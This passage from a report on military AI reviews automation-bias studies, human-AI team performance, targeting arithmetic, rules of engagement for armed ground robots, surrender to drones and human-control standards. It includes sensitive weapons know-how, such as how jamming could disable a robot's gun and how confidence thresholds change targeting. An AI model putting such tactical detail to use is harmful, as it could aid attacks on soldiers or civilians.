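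| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted figures account for age, sex, background in AI, trust in AI and practice scores. Their 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both figures probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the adviser and so had nothing to change.

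The last row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more prone to it than to automation bias. But the row counts every participant who kept an answer after receiving correct advice, apparently including those whose answer was already correct. They concede that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about errors of commission but almost none about aversion.

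It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Skill at the task may be part of the reason. The cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a source described as well tested. The cadets still did better after the adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Knowledge of AI does not explain the difference. The cadets had much more of it, but once the analysis separated cadets from the public, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

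One result suggests that cadets were better calibrated than the matched public group. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public group changed their answers almost as often when the adviser was still in testing (11.4%) as when it was well tested (11.7%).

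Several limits make it risky to apply these figures to a war.

- The cadets were volunteers from a class of 529 who received a small amount of course credit. They were students, not officers who review targets for a living.
- The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and the cadets took it three years later.
- Participants had little time, but they faced no danger, fatigue or commander demanding 1,000 targets a day.
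- Nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission.
- The advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. A targeting system that is nearly always right could therefore produce more misplaced trust than this one did.

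### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people were far easier to sway. Participants saw eight images in a row for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

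The robot told participants that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 participants in the second experiment, which was online, did so 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and in the second, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed text.

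Participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with, and they never learned which answers were right. Deferring to a second opinion under those conditions isn't foolish, even if the opinion turns out to be worthless. They were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which is the safer way to err. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task did not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police.

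The West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's features with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked image again. This probably explains part of the difference in results, although the studies also differed in their participants and in how the adviser presented itself. The contrast suggests that a reviewer with a usable picture will resist bad advice much better than one who has to rely on memory or a summary.

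Other research gives no single rate of automation bias that a force could plan around. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that many studies of AI assistance reported automation bias while others reported little or none. The studies that did find it differed on its causes.

### Pairs compared with their better member

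Many experiments confirm that a human-AI pair can do worse than its better member. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

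The result depended on which member was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

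Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human reviewer would be least able to spot a machine's mistakes when the machine is much better than the reviewer at the task.

More capable AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the comparison. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Most published figures from the Air Force's DASH experiments leave out the pair instead.

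A supporter of full delegation can fairly cite these results for any task in which the machine is already better. But the results mostly come from civilian tasks without an enemy, and they combine very different measures of performance. An overall accuracy score may treat a missed fighter and a dead civilian as equal errors. A reviewer who can cancel attacks but not order new ones might lower that score while saving civilians.

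The two analyses also suggest giving people a different part of the task from the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so both did much the same job. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided some of the work did better than those that didn't, whether measured against the person alone or against the better of the two members. This is only a correlation, but it favours giving an officer a distinct job, such as finding out who lives in a building, over asking the officer to repeat the software's identification.

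### Ten fighters among 200 people

When real targets are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose a drone watches 10 fighters and 190 civilians, and its software detects 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. On average, it flags 9.5 fighters and 9.5 civilians, so half the people it flags are civilians.

Now suppose a reviewer with separate information rejects 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real fighters. If the reviewer checks everyone on the list, 1.9 civilians and 8.55 fighters remain. If the reviewer simply defers to the software in a share *d* of cases, the numbers remaining are:

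civilians = 9.5 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*)

fighters = 9.5 × (0.9 + 0.1*d*)

| Review | Civilians left | Fighters left | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Reviewer defers in 60% of cases | 6.5 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Reviewer checks every case | 1.9 | 8.6 | 18% |

All the rates are invented, though 60% is close to how often people deferred to Holbrook's robot. With that much deference, review removes about a third of the wrongly flagged civilians instead of four-fifths. The results in the table also depend on the reviewer having information separate from the software's. A reviewer who saw only the same blurred picture would probably catch far fewer than 80% of the false alarms.

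Better software would help as much as a diligent reviewer. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of civilians, the list would contain 1.9 civilians and 9.5 fighters without any review, making it 17% civilian. This only partly supports delegation, because the same reviewer, checking every case on this shorter list, would cut the civilian share to about 4%. Neither improvement addresses errors of omission, which arise when the software misses fighters and the reviewer looks only at the people it flags.

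The Patriot crews faced a much more lopsided mix. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks within the Patriots' remit in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie had passed in front of a Patriot radar and the system had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been false, even though an operator who had seen it classify thousands of aircraft correctly would have had good reason to trust it.

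### What might help people catch mistakes

Training with known failures, which would show soldiers when a system goes wrong, has fairly good indirect support. Patriot crews could practise with false tracks caused by radar interference, and targets with outdated files could be planted in a headquarters exercise. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when they know from experience that a machine's accuracy varies. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but cadets are not randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy may attract people who are already good at such tasks.

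A short course could even do harm. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, and their account of Tesla's driver-assistance system shows why a few warnings are not enough. A driver who died in a 2016 crash had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel. Tesla later added more alerts in a software update, but the company required no training, and drivers could easily ignore the instructions. An army should therefore test whether its operators catch planted errors, not just check that they attended the course.

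Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This alone does not prevent automation bias, since Holbrook's participants and the cadets all answered first and many still gave up correct answers. Answering first may reduce the bias, but neither study can show by how much because neither included a group that saw the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

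Recording a judgement first is useful mainly because it reveals disagreement. An officer who identifies a building as a school when the software classifies it as a barracks could then request a new image instead of choosing between the two answers, and rules of engagement could require that request. But a staff that has to judge each building from scratch loses much of the speed the software was meant to provide, so a force might reserve the procedure for targets near civilians.

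The evidence on **explanations** is the most contradictory. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations did not significantly affect how well human-AI pairs performed. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but this result was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Ziadeh and Knoche describe an explanation that raised users' confidence in one system and made them doubt their conclusions in another. They also found that experts in a field rely less on explanations of single recommendations and care more about how the model works overall.

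The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. A fluent paragraph on why a building is a command post may persuade a tired officer without giving them anything to check. The date of the latest image and a list of missing sources would be less persuasive but more useful. At Minab, a prominent note that the imagery was seven years old would have given staff a specific reason to look again.

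The last proposal is to keep the same people and machines together for a long time. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers should start by treating opaque autonomous systems somewhat like working dogs, and see themselves as "handlers" instead of users. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but can learn from long experience what the dog does well, what distracts it and when to hold it back. The handler also remains responsible for what the dog does.

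The comparison is useful because it does not require the machine to be transparent. Wood also separates *performance trust*, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon might reliably find and hit vehicles whether or not there are civilians beside them. A handler who has watched it succeed a hundred times on an empty range has good grounds for performance trust but no evidence of how it would behave in a town.

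Wood argues the point without testing it experimentally. The closest evidence is a three-month trial described in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-two US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced an imaginary war and chose among five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After they answered, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers.

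About half of the cadets changed their answer, whether the adviser was a robot (49%) or a human (48%). The adviser then recommended the reverse, protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original answer. The dilemma had no correct solution, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. But judgements that shift this easily are a weak safeguard against bad advice.

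The cadets could still be influenced by the adviser after three months together, but the trial does not show that lasting pairing made them easier to influence, because it had no comparison group that had only just met the adviser. A better test would compare new and long-standing pairs on planted errors, including errors in conditions they had never practised. It should also test them again after a software update, which could suddenly change how the machine behaves and leave its handler relying on experience that no longer applies.

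## Rules of engagement for mixed teams

Rules of engagement define when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. In a mixed team, they have to cover the machines as well as the soldiers. They are also the natural place to require an officer who disagrees with the software about a building to request a new image, since the officer is more likely to do so if ordered to.

The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a guide for American military lawyers, notes that the standing US rules of engagement are secret. Most countries also classify their rules for real operations. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a useful public guide, written by four military lawyers and officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. It offers a menu of numbered rules that any country can adapt.

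### Law, rules and settings

National authorities, or sometimes the governing body of an organisation such as NATO or the UN, approve the rules of engagement. Operations staff usually draft them with a legal adviser. Some countries treat them as guidance and others as binding commands. A commander may tighten the rules but not loosen them.

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but they can never permit what the law forbids. For example, proportionality can allow an attack that will probably kill civilians, but rules of engagement can forbid any attack in which staff foresee civilian harm. Rules of engagement also don't assign tasks, so "search the barn" is an ordinary order, while "no firing into the barn" is a rule of engagement.

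A technical setting that changes who gets attacked should need the same approval as a rule of engagement, and so should a software update that changes what the machine recognises. For example, if software labels a person a fighter when its confidence exceeds 90%, an engineer could lower that threshold to 80% in a minute without changing the rules. The software would then propose more targets, probably including more civilians. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, Israeli commanders made this kind of decision when they accepted a level of confidence.

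Existing rules treat some weapons differently according to how much a person decides. Cole and colleagues list separate permissions for land mines that a soldier detonates by command and for "controlled" naval mines, which cannot explode until someone sends an arming order. They also allow fire at a target that someone can observe unless a rule restricts it, but forbid unobserved indirect fire unless a rule authorises it. A robot that fires after losing its link resembles unobserved fire, because no person can see the target. A force could sensibly forbid such fire by default unless a rule authorises it, and this would require no new legal theory.

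### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence units have long varied a crew's authority by situation. Army Study Guide, an unofficial American training site, gives three "weapon control statuses":

- *Weapons free*: fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold*: do not fire except in self-defence or in response to a formal order.

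Suppose a crew is tracking 100 aircraft and has identified 90 as friendly and four as hostile, but can't identify the other six. On "free", it may fire at the four hostile aircraft and the six unknown ones. On "tight", it may fire only at the four hostile ones, and on "hold", at none unless it is ordered to or is attacked. If one of the six is an airliner with a broken transponder, changing from "tight" to "free" puts its passengers at risk. An officer can make that change with a word over the radio, which makes a similar scheme attractive for ground robots.

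A weapons control status sets how certain an identification must be, but not who makes it. A Patriot battery can be on "tight" whether or not its automatic mode is on. A mixed team therefore needs one setting for the standard of identification and another for the machine's authority. The 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 shows the danger of an officer misjudging the combined effect of two settings.

The statuses also suit the air better than the ground. Many aircraft carry transponders and follow known routes, but a farmer cannot answer an electronic challenge. On land, "free" would mean shooting at anyone not known to be friendly, which the law forbids because it presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. Even in the air, a human crew on "free" might hesitate to fire on an unknown aircraft climbing slowly out of a civilian airport, whereas software would hold fire only if someone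 had anticipated that case.

The self-defence exception under "hold" is also a problem. It lets a crew protect their lives, but copying it into an uncrewed robot's instructions would let the robot shoot people to protect itself from damage.

### What the rules must settle

**Who may activate the machine or change its mode?** Cole and colleagues describe "retained" rules, which stay dormant until a named commander activates them for a single case, a period, an area or a mission. An automatic firing mode could work the same way. A platoon leader might be allowed to unlock a robot's gun for targets that a soldier approves one by one, while only a higher commander could activate a mode in which the robot selects targets. CNAS would require whoever authorises such a weapon to know how it is likely to perform, what the target is and whether civilians are in the area. A commander ten kilometres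 away would need the platoon leader's help to know whether civilians are there.

The limits on where and for how long the robot may fire depend on each other. If the leader can see that nobody is within *b* metres of the area where the robot may fire, someone approaching at *v* metres per second needs at least *b*/*v* seconds to reach it. With 300 metres of empty ground, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs about three and a half minutes, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs only 22 seconds. Permission to fire for an hour is therefore reasonable only if somebody keeps watching or nobody can get in. The list of permitted target types should also be shorter when the robot is harder to supervise, and armoured vehicles should be added to it long before people are.

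**Independent confirmation.** The Sanremo menu lets a commander require visual identification plus a chosen number of other means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals or the target's movements. The rule should also require a second source, such as a soldier with binoculars, so that the checks don't share the same errors. In the earlier example, software wrongly flagged 9.5 civilians on average. A second check with the same error rate would reduce that to about 0.5 if its errors were independent, though it would also wrongly clear about 0.5 fighters on average. If both checks used the same blurred camera, the second might not clear any of the civilians.

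In some modes, a person has a limited time to veto an attack before the machine fires. That time has to allow for several proposals at once. If three arrive together and each takes 20 seconds to check, a 30-second window ends before the soldier has checked the second and third. The window would have to be at least 60 seconds, or the machine would have to make one proposal at a time. Even then, a distracted soldier would permit an attack by doing nothing, so a platoon's robot should need a soldier's approval before it fires.

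CNAS objects to any general requirement for human supervision throughout an attack. It would take 40 operators to watch the 40 munitions of a CBU-105, which attack within seconds of their release. Such a requirement might also push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians. The objection is sound for munitions that a person has just sent against a known group of vehicles, but much weaker for a ground robot that can wait a minute while someone looks at its images.

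When the person and the machine disagree, the easiest rule to apply is that either can stop an attack and both must agree to start one. Aboard the Vincennes, such a rule would have made the crew treat the system's correct identification of the airliner as a reason for doubt. But software that wrongly labels a gun position as civilian could protect it indefinitely, so a higher commander could retain the power to overrule the software after seeing fresh evidence. The rule should never stop soldiers from defending themselves with their own weapons.

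Laurie Blank argues in *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark*, an essay in the Chicago Journal of International Law, that the law still applies when equipment fails. A force keeps its legal duties even if an enemy jams or destroys the sensors and links it relies on to take precautions. The rules should therefore give separate instructions for a robot's movement and its weapons after a lost link, because stopping the robot is often safe, but leaving its gun active rarely is.

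A transfer of authority should end with the receiver saying that they have control, as pilots do when one takes over from the other. Otherwise two people may each think the other is watching.

**Recording and reporting.** CNAS calls for an investigation of every unintended attack on noncombatants and lists possible causes, including poor training, faulty intelligence, malfunction and hacking. To tell these causes apart, investigators need the software version, the rules in force, the images the operator saw, and the time of each approval. A weapon that flies without a communications link can still carry a recorder, though the force may never recover it. Refusals are also worth recording, because operators who never refuse anything may not be checking what they approve.

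No list of rules will cover everything. Human subordinates fill the gaps by using the commander's intent, which Hepworth and colleagues describe as the operation's purpose, method and end state. They find that several principles of command by intent apply to machines only in some contexts. The Sanremo approach suggests a limit on machine initiative, because it requires commanders to assume that they have no authority, beyond self-defence, for actions the rules do not mention. A robot could use its initiative to find a way around a ditch, but should not fire if the rules do not mention firing.

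### Robots and self-defence

Under the Sanremo scheme, a robot with nobody aboard is property. The rules available for protecting a military unit's property range from a ban on using force to permission to use deadly force, with separate rules for mission-essential equipment. If losing the property would put lives in imminent danger, defending it counts as defending those people. National laws differ on how far soldiers may go to protect property.

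In an armed conflict, enemy fighters who attack a robot are already lawful targets. The difficult cases involve civilians, or operations short of war. If villagers start stripping the batteries from a parked robot, its operator can shout a warning, drive it away or lock its gun. If none of that works, the force should accept the loss. This would not apply if someone were turning the robot's machine gun towards a soldier, or if the robot were carrying a casualty.

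A force that never defends its robots may lose many of them, and each one could give an enemy a working weapon. That risk is a good reason to build guns that disable themselves when someone tampers with them, but a poor reason to broaden the exception for danger to life. Nearly every sensor protects someone indirectly, so a generous reading of the exception would permit lethal force to protect any camera.

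A robot may also be able to protect a soldier. The right of self-defence belongs to the soldier and the unit, and the robot is a means of exercising it, like a rifle. The robot raises no special difficulty if a soldier approves the shot, but the hard case is an ambush that leaves no time for approval.

Cole and colleagues allow force in response to either a *hostile act*, which is an attack, or *hostile intent*, which is the threat of an imminent attack. A robot can detect gunfire fairly directly, but to judge intent it may have to decide whether a man reaching into a bag wants a pistol or a phone. A narrow permission could let the robot return fire only at the source of shots at soldiers, only while the shooting continues, and only in an arc with no friendly troops or civilians. The last condition matters because gunfire alone doesn't show which side is shooting. In Ramos's account, the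 platoon wounded two of its own Rangers even though several sources of information agreed.

An isolated outpost with open ground on all sides might meet these conditions, but the farm does not, because the family could be in the room behind the gunman. A supporter of delegation can fairly object that this rule could get a soldier killed. But soldiers at the farm can shoot back themselves, and they have a better chance of noticing who else is there.

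### Surrendering to a machine

The law forbids attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) adds that the offer must be genuine and that the other side must be able to accept it in the circumstances. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether soldiers on the ground can surrender to aircraft. During the Iraq war, two insurgents tried to surrender to an American helicopter crew, which killed them after receiving legal advice that they could not surrender to an aircraft.

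The article takes the more flexible view that whether a soldier can surrender to a drone depends on the case. Under Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme, a Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline, raises both hands when a drone appears, waits for it to move up and down in acknowledgement, and follows it to Ukrainian troops. The article compares the drone's operator to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners, and concludes that the surrender takes effect once the soldier obeys the drone, even if the drone is unarmed. From then on, the captors owe the prisoner protection, food and medical care, although a quadcopter can provide little of this. They may not refuse a surrender just because guarding the prisoner would be inconvenient.

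Surrenders involving machines have become much more common since then.

- In July 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), flying drones and explosive ground robots hit a Russian position. When another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the survivors surrendered, and drones escorted them to Ukrainian lines.
- In January 2026, three Russians gave themselves up to an armed ground robot near Lyman. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes how they approached one by one, took off their gear and lay down.
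- Near Huliaipole, Russians surrendered after hearing a machine gun and only later learned that a robot had fired it. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) says that soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner.
- In another case, a drone with a loudspeaker told two Russians to lay down their weapons while an armed robot covered the area. OBOZ.UA reports that operators watched to see whether they obeyed.

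*Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* (Lowy Institute) quotes Fedorov as saying that more than 100 Russians surrendered because of unmanned systems in a single winter. In October 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reported Kyiv's claim of a much larger capture, in which Ukrainian forces dropped robots behind enemy lines and used armoured vehicles packed with explosives.

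Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian units, officials or manufacturers, who have little reason to publish a surrender that went wrong. The cases show that people can surrender to a machine with a human operator, but not that a machine can recognise surrender by itself. Euromaidan Press calls the robot at Lyman autonomous, but the Lowy Institute calls it remotely piloted, and Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* calls it remotely operated.

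Critics of autonomous weapons argue that software cannot read the subtle signs that distinguish a fighter from someone surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers that modern autonomous weapons, despite real limitations, are a step towards less brutal warfare. That may be true of a weapon that attacks only armoured vehicles, since the crew can climb out and walk away. A weapon that targets people has to recognise raised hands, a white cloth, or a wounded man who cannot lift his arms. Until trials show that it can, the rules should not let it search for people without a link to a human operator.

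Soldiers may fear that a man with raised hands is hiding a grenade, but a robot's operator can wait and look again because a false surrender would endanger only the machine. The rules should therefore require the operator to cease fire at any apparent sign of surrender.

The rules should also make clear that accepting a surrender is a duty. *Russian soldier took off his body armour, raised his hands*, a Censor.NET report, says that a drone operator "decides to give" a Russian the chance to become a prisoner. But the operator was legally required to accept the surrender once the man had made his intention to surrender clear and the operator could safely lead him in. The rules should also say that silence must not be treated as a threat. Cole and colleagues note that ignoring a warning may be evidence of hostile intent, but a person deafened by shelling may not hear a loudspeaker.

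The danger may also come from the prisoner's own side. UA.NEWS's *Soldiers from the 42nd Mechanized Brigade evacuated a wounded invader* reports that a Russian drone struck a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender, and that Ukrainians then evacuated him with a ground robot. Aktuálně.cz's *Rusové zaútočili na vlastního vojáka* adds that nobody could verify the circumstances independently. The Sanremo menu treats prisoners as part of the force that holds them for the purposes of self-defence. If control through a drone is enough to make someone a prisoner, the captors may defend that person as a member of their own force.

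### Allies with different rules

Allied forces rarely have identical rules of engagement. Cole and colleagues include a sample chart for a naval operation by four countries. One country's ships may fire warning shots freely, another's need permission from a higher authority, and a third's may not fire them at all. Only the fourth country's forces may board other ships. The commander can use the chart to give each job to a force that is allowed to do it.

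The same method would work for robots. Suppose country A lets a machine select vehicles inside a closed zone, while country B requires a person to approve every target. A's robots could guard the zone while B's searched a village. Applying B's rule to everyone would be simpler, but Cole and colleagues advise negotiating instead of settling for the lowest common denominator.

Rules are harder to set for machines that the two forces share. If A's operator hands a robot to B's operator, the robot should switch to B's rule immediately. If B's operator hands it to A's, it should keep B's rule until A's commander activates the wider permission. Sharing information can also make B take part in an attack that its own rules forbid, for example if B's drone finds a vehicle that A's weapon then attacks automatically. The Sanremo menu lets a force forbid the use of another force's information for identifying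 targets. A country in B's position instead needs to limit what its allies may do with the information it supplies.

Secrecy makes all this harder. Allies may not want to show each other their full rules, yet a shared robot has to carry them in some form. An enemy who captures the robot might read them, much as Ukrainian investigators read the unencrypted computers in Russian drones. A force should load only the limits the robot needs for its current mission, and encrypt them.

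### Which rules software can apply

The 11 steps in Cole and colleagues' model targeting checklist differ greatly in how easily software could apply them. Software can readily check whether the orders authorise an attack, whether the target is on a no-strike list, and whether the rules permit any civilian harm at all. It can also estimate how many people are nearby, compare alternative targets, and keep watching after an attack has begun. It is much harder for software to judge whether destroying a bridge today offers a definite military advantage, or whether the expected deaths would be excessive.

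An article in Asia Times makes the usual objection to coding the law, that targeting needs context-specific judgements, including about harm to civilians. The objection is convincing for proportionality, since the law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the value of a captured bridge depends on the rest of the campaign.

Many prohibitions, however, need no such weighing. Software can stop the gun from firing outside a marked area, after a set time, or when the last approval is too old. Each condition can only remove a permission that a person has given. A commander can even avoid the weighing of lives by banning every attack in which civilian harm is foreseeable. Such a ban is stricter than the law requires and would reward an enemy who hides among civilians, but it gives a machine a clearer instruction.

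De Boisboissel's proposal for "red lines" follows this approach. Designers would build limits into a machine's software that the rest of its programming could not override. These limits would cover technical constraints, legal and ethical rules, and unwanted behaviour. Where designers could not prove mathematically that the machine was safe, they would restrict it to known situations. De Boisboissel doubts that anyone can code ethical reasoning in full.

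The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had designed an early system of this kind, the "ethical governor", by 2009. It was a separate program between the part of an armed robot that proposed an attack and the weapon itself. It allowed the attack only if no prohibition applied and an obligation required it. It then searched for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location.

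The governor could do this because the cemetery was in its data. Even a simple prohibition can fail if the data behind it is wrong. A rule never to attack a school would not have saved the children at Minab, because the main database still listed the building as a military site. A geographic limit similarly depends on accurate position data. If jamming makes a robot's position uncertain by 20 metres, the robot should stay at least 20 metres inside its boundary, and lock its gun if it cannot.

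More recent work, such as the DASH experiments, treats rules of engagement as data for planning software. In July 2026, the Air Force changed the rules partway through, which is a useful test because software that keeps following the old rules could quickly produce unlawful or forbidden plans. The official account doesn't say whether the tools applied the change correctly. For legal tests, the *Field manual* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offers land, sea and air scenarios that governments can use to stress-test their rules for autonomous weapons.

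### A card for the platoon

Soldiers often carry a short card that summarises the rules for their mission. The example card below is for the platoon at the farm, with its two unarmed drones and its armed ground robot. It assumes an armed conflict in which enemy fighters are lawful targets.

1. Nothing here limits your right to defend yourself and your unit with your own weapon.
2. The robot's gun stays locked until the platoon leader unlocks it. Anyone may lock it again.
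3. The robot may fire only inside the marked arc, only before 15:30, and only at enemy fighters.
4. A soldier must approve each target from a live picture, and a second source must confirm it. An approval lasts five seconds. No answer means no.
5. If you and the software disagree about a target, do not use the robot's gun. Get another look.
6. Do not use the robot's gun if a possible civilian is within 10 metres of the target or the line of fire. The robot must stop by itself if anyone enters that space.
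7. If the link fails, the robot stops, its gun locks and every approval lapses. The leader may unlock the gun only after seeing a new picture.
8. If anyone appears to surrender, cease fire and direct them to a soldier. Do not treat silence as a threat.
9. Do not shoot civilians to save an empty robot.
10. Save the recordings. Report every shot, refusal and lost link.

Suppose a soldier has approved firing on a machine-gunner at the corner of a farmhouse, and the robot is shooting from 150 metres away. A child runs out of a door six metres from the line of fire and, at three metres per second, will reach it in two seconds. The soldier might need a second to notice and 0.7 seconds to press the stop button. The signal takes another half second, and bullets already in the air take about 0.2 seconds to land. The total is 2.4 seconds, which is too late. Software that spots the child and stops the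 gun in 0.4 seconds would leave more than a second to spare.

This is a strong argument for letting the machine stop on its own, but the software may miss the child. The soldier is then the only safeguard, and in 2.4 seconds the child covers 7.2 metres. The 10-metre margin would be enough if the child had started outside it. The card fails here because it covers only people the soldier can see, and the child was behind a door. Rule 6 should also forbid the robot to fire within 10 metres of a door that might hide a civilian. The robot could not then fire at this gunner, and the platoon would have to wait, move the robot or use a soldier with a rifle.

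An enemy could also use jamming to disable the robot's gun. Suppose the robot locks its gun after one second without a signal, and the leader needs 15 seconds to examine a new picture and unlock it. Jamming the link for one second in every 15 could then keep the gun locked almost permanently. Letting approvals survive a two-second interruption would prevent this, but the enemy could jam for longer, and the robot could keep firing for the first two seconds with nobody able to stop it.

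The rule protects the family in the house but endangers a squad that has started across the farmyard because the robot was covering it. No change to the robot's settings removes that danger, so the card needs an eleventh rule telling soldiers not to cross open ground with the robot as their only cover.

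## Human control, human command and responsibility

The platoon's card limits what its robot may do, but it does not settle how much of an attack a person must decide. Governments have debated that for more than a decade, mostly by proposing short phrases for the human role. The main ones are "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment", "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and "meaningful human command". These similar phrases lead to different judgments of an officer who launches drones and then cannot contact them.

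### Four standards

**Meaningful human control** is the most widely used phrase, according to Boardman and McNeish, and the campaign group Article 36 popularised it. Hepworth and colleagues define it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. Most definitions share four elements: operators with enough training and information to decide, a means of intervening and time to use it, a system that has proved predictable in tests, and a framework for holding people accountable. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, endorsed the phrase in a joint statement, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

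The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment over the use of force. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in this short document and complains that it never states what a commander must do before using the weapon.

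Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new phrase combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control", and leaves open how much of either a given context needs.

**Meaningful human command** is the alternative that Hepworth and colleagues prefer. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for instructions that a commander gives a weapon in advance, modelled on patients' directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The commander states the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to achieve the intent within those bounds.

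### The American directive in 2026

The American standard may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

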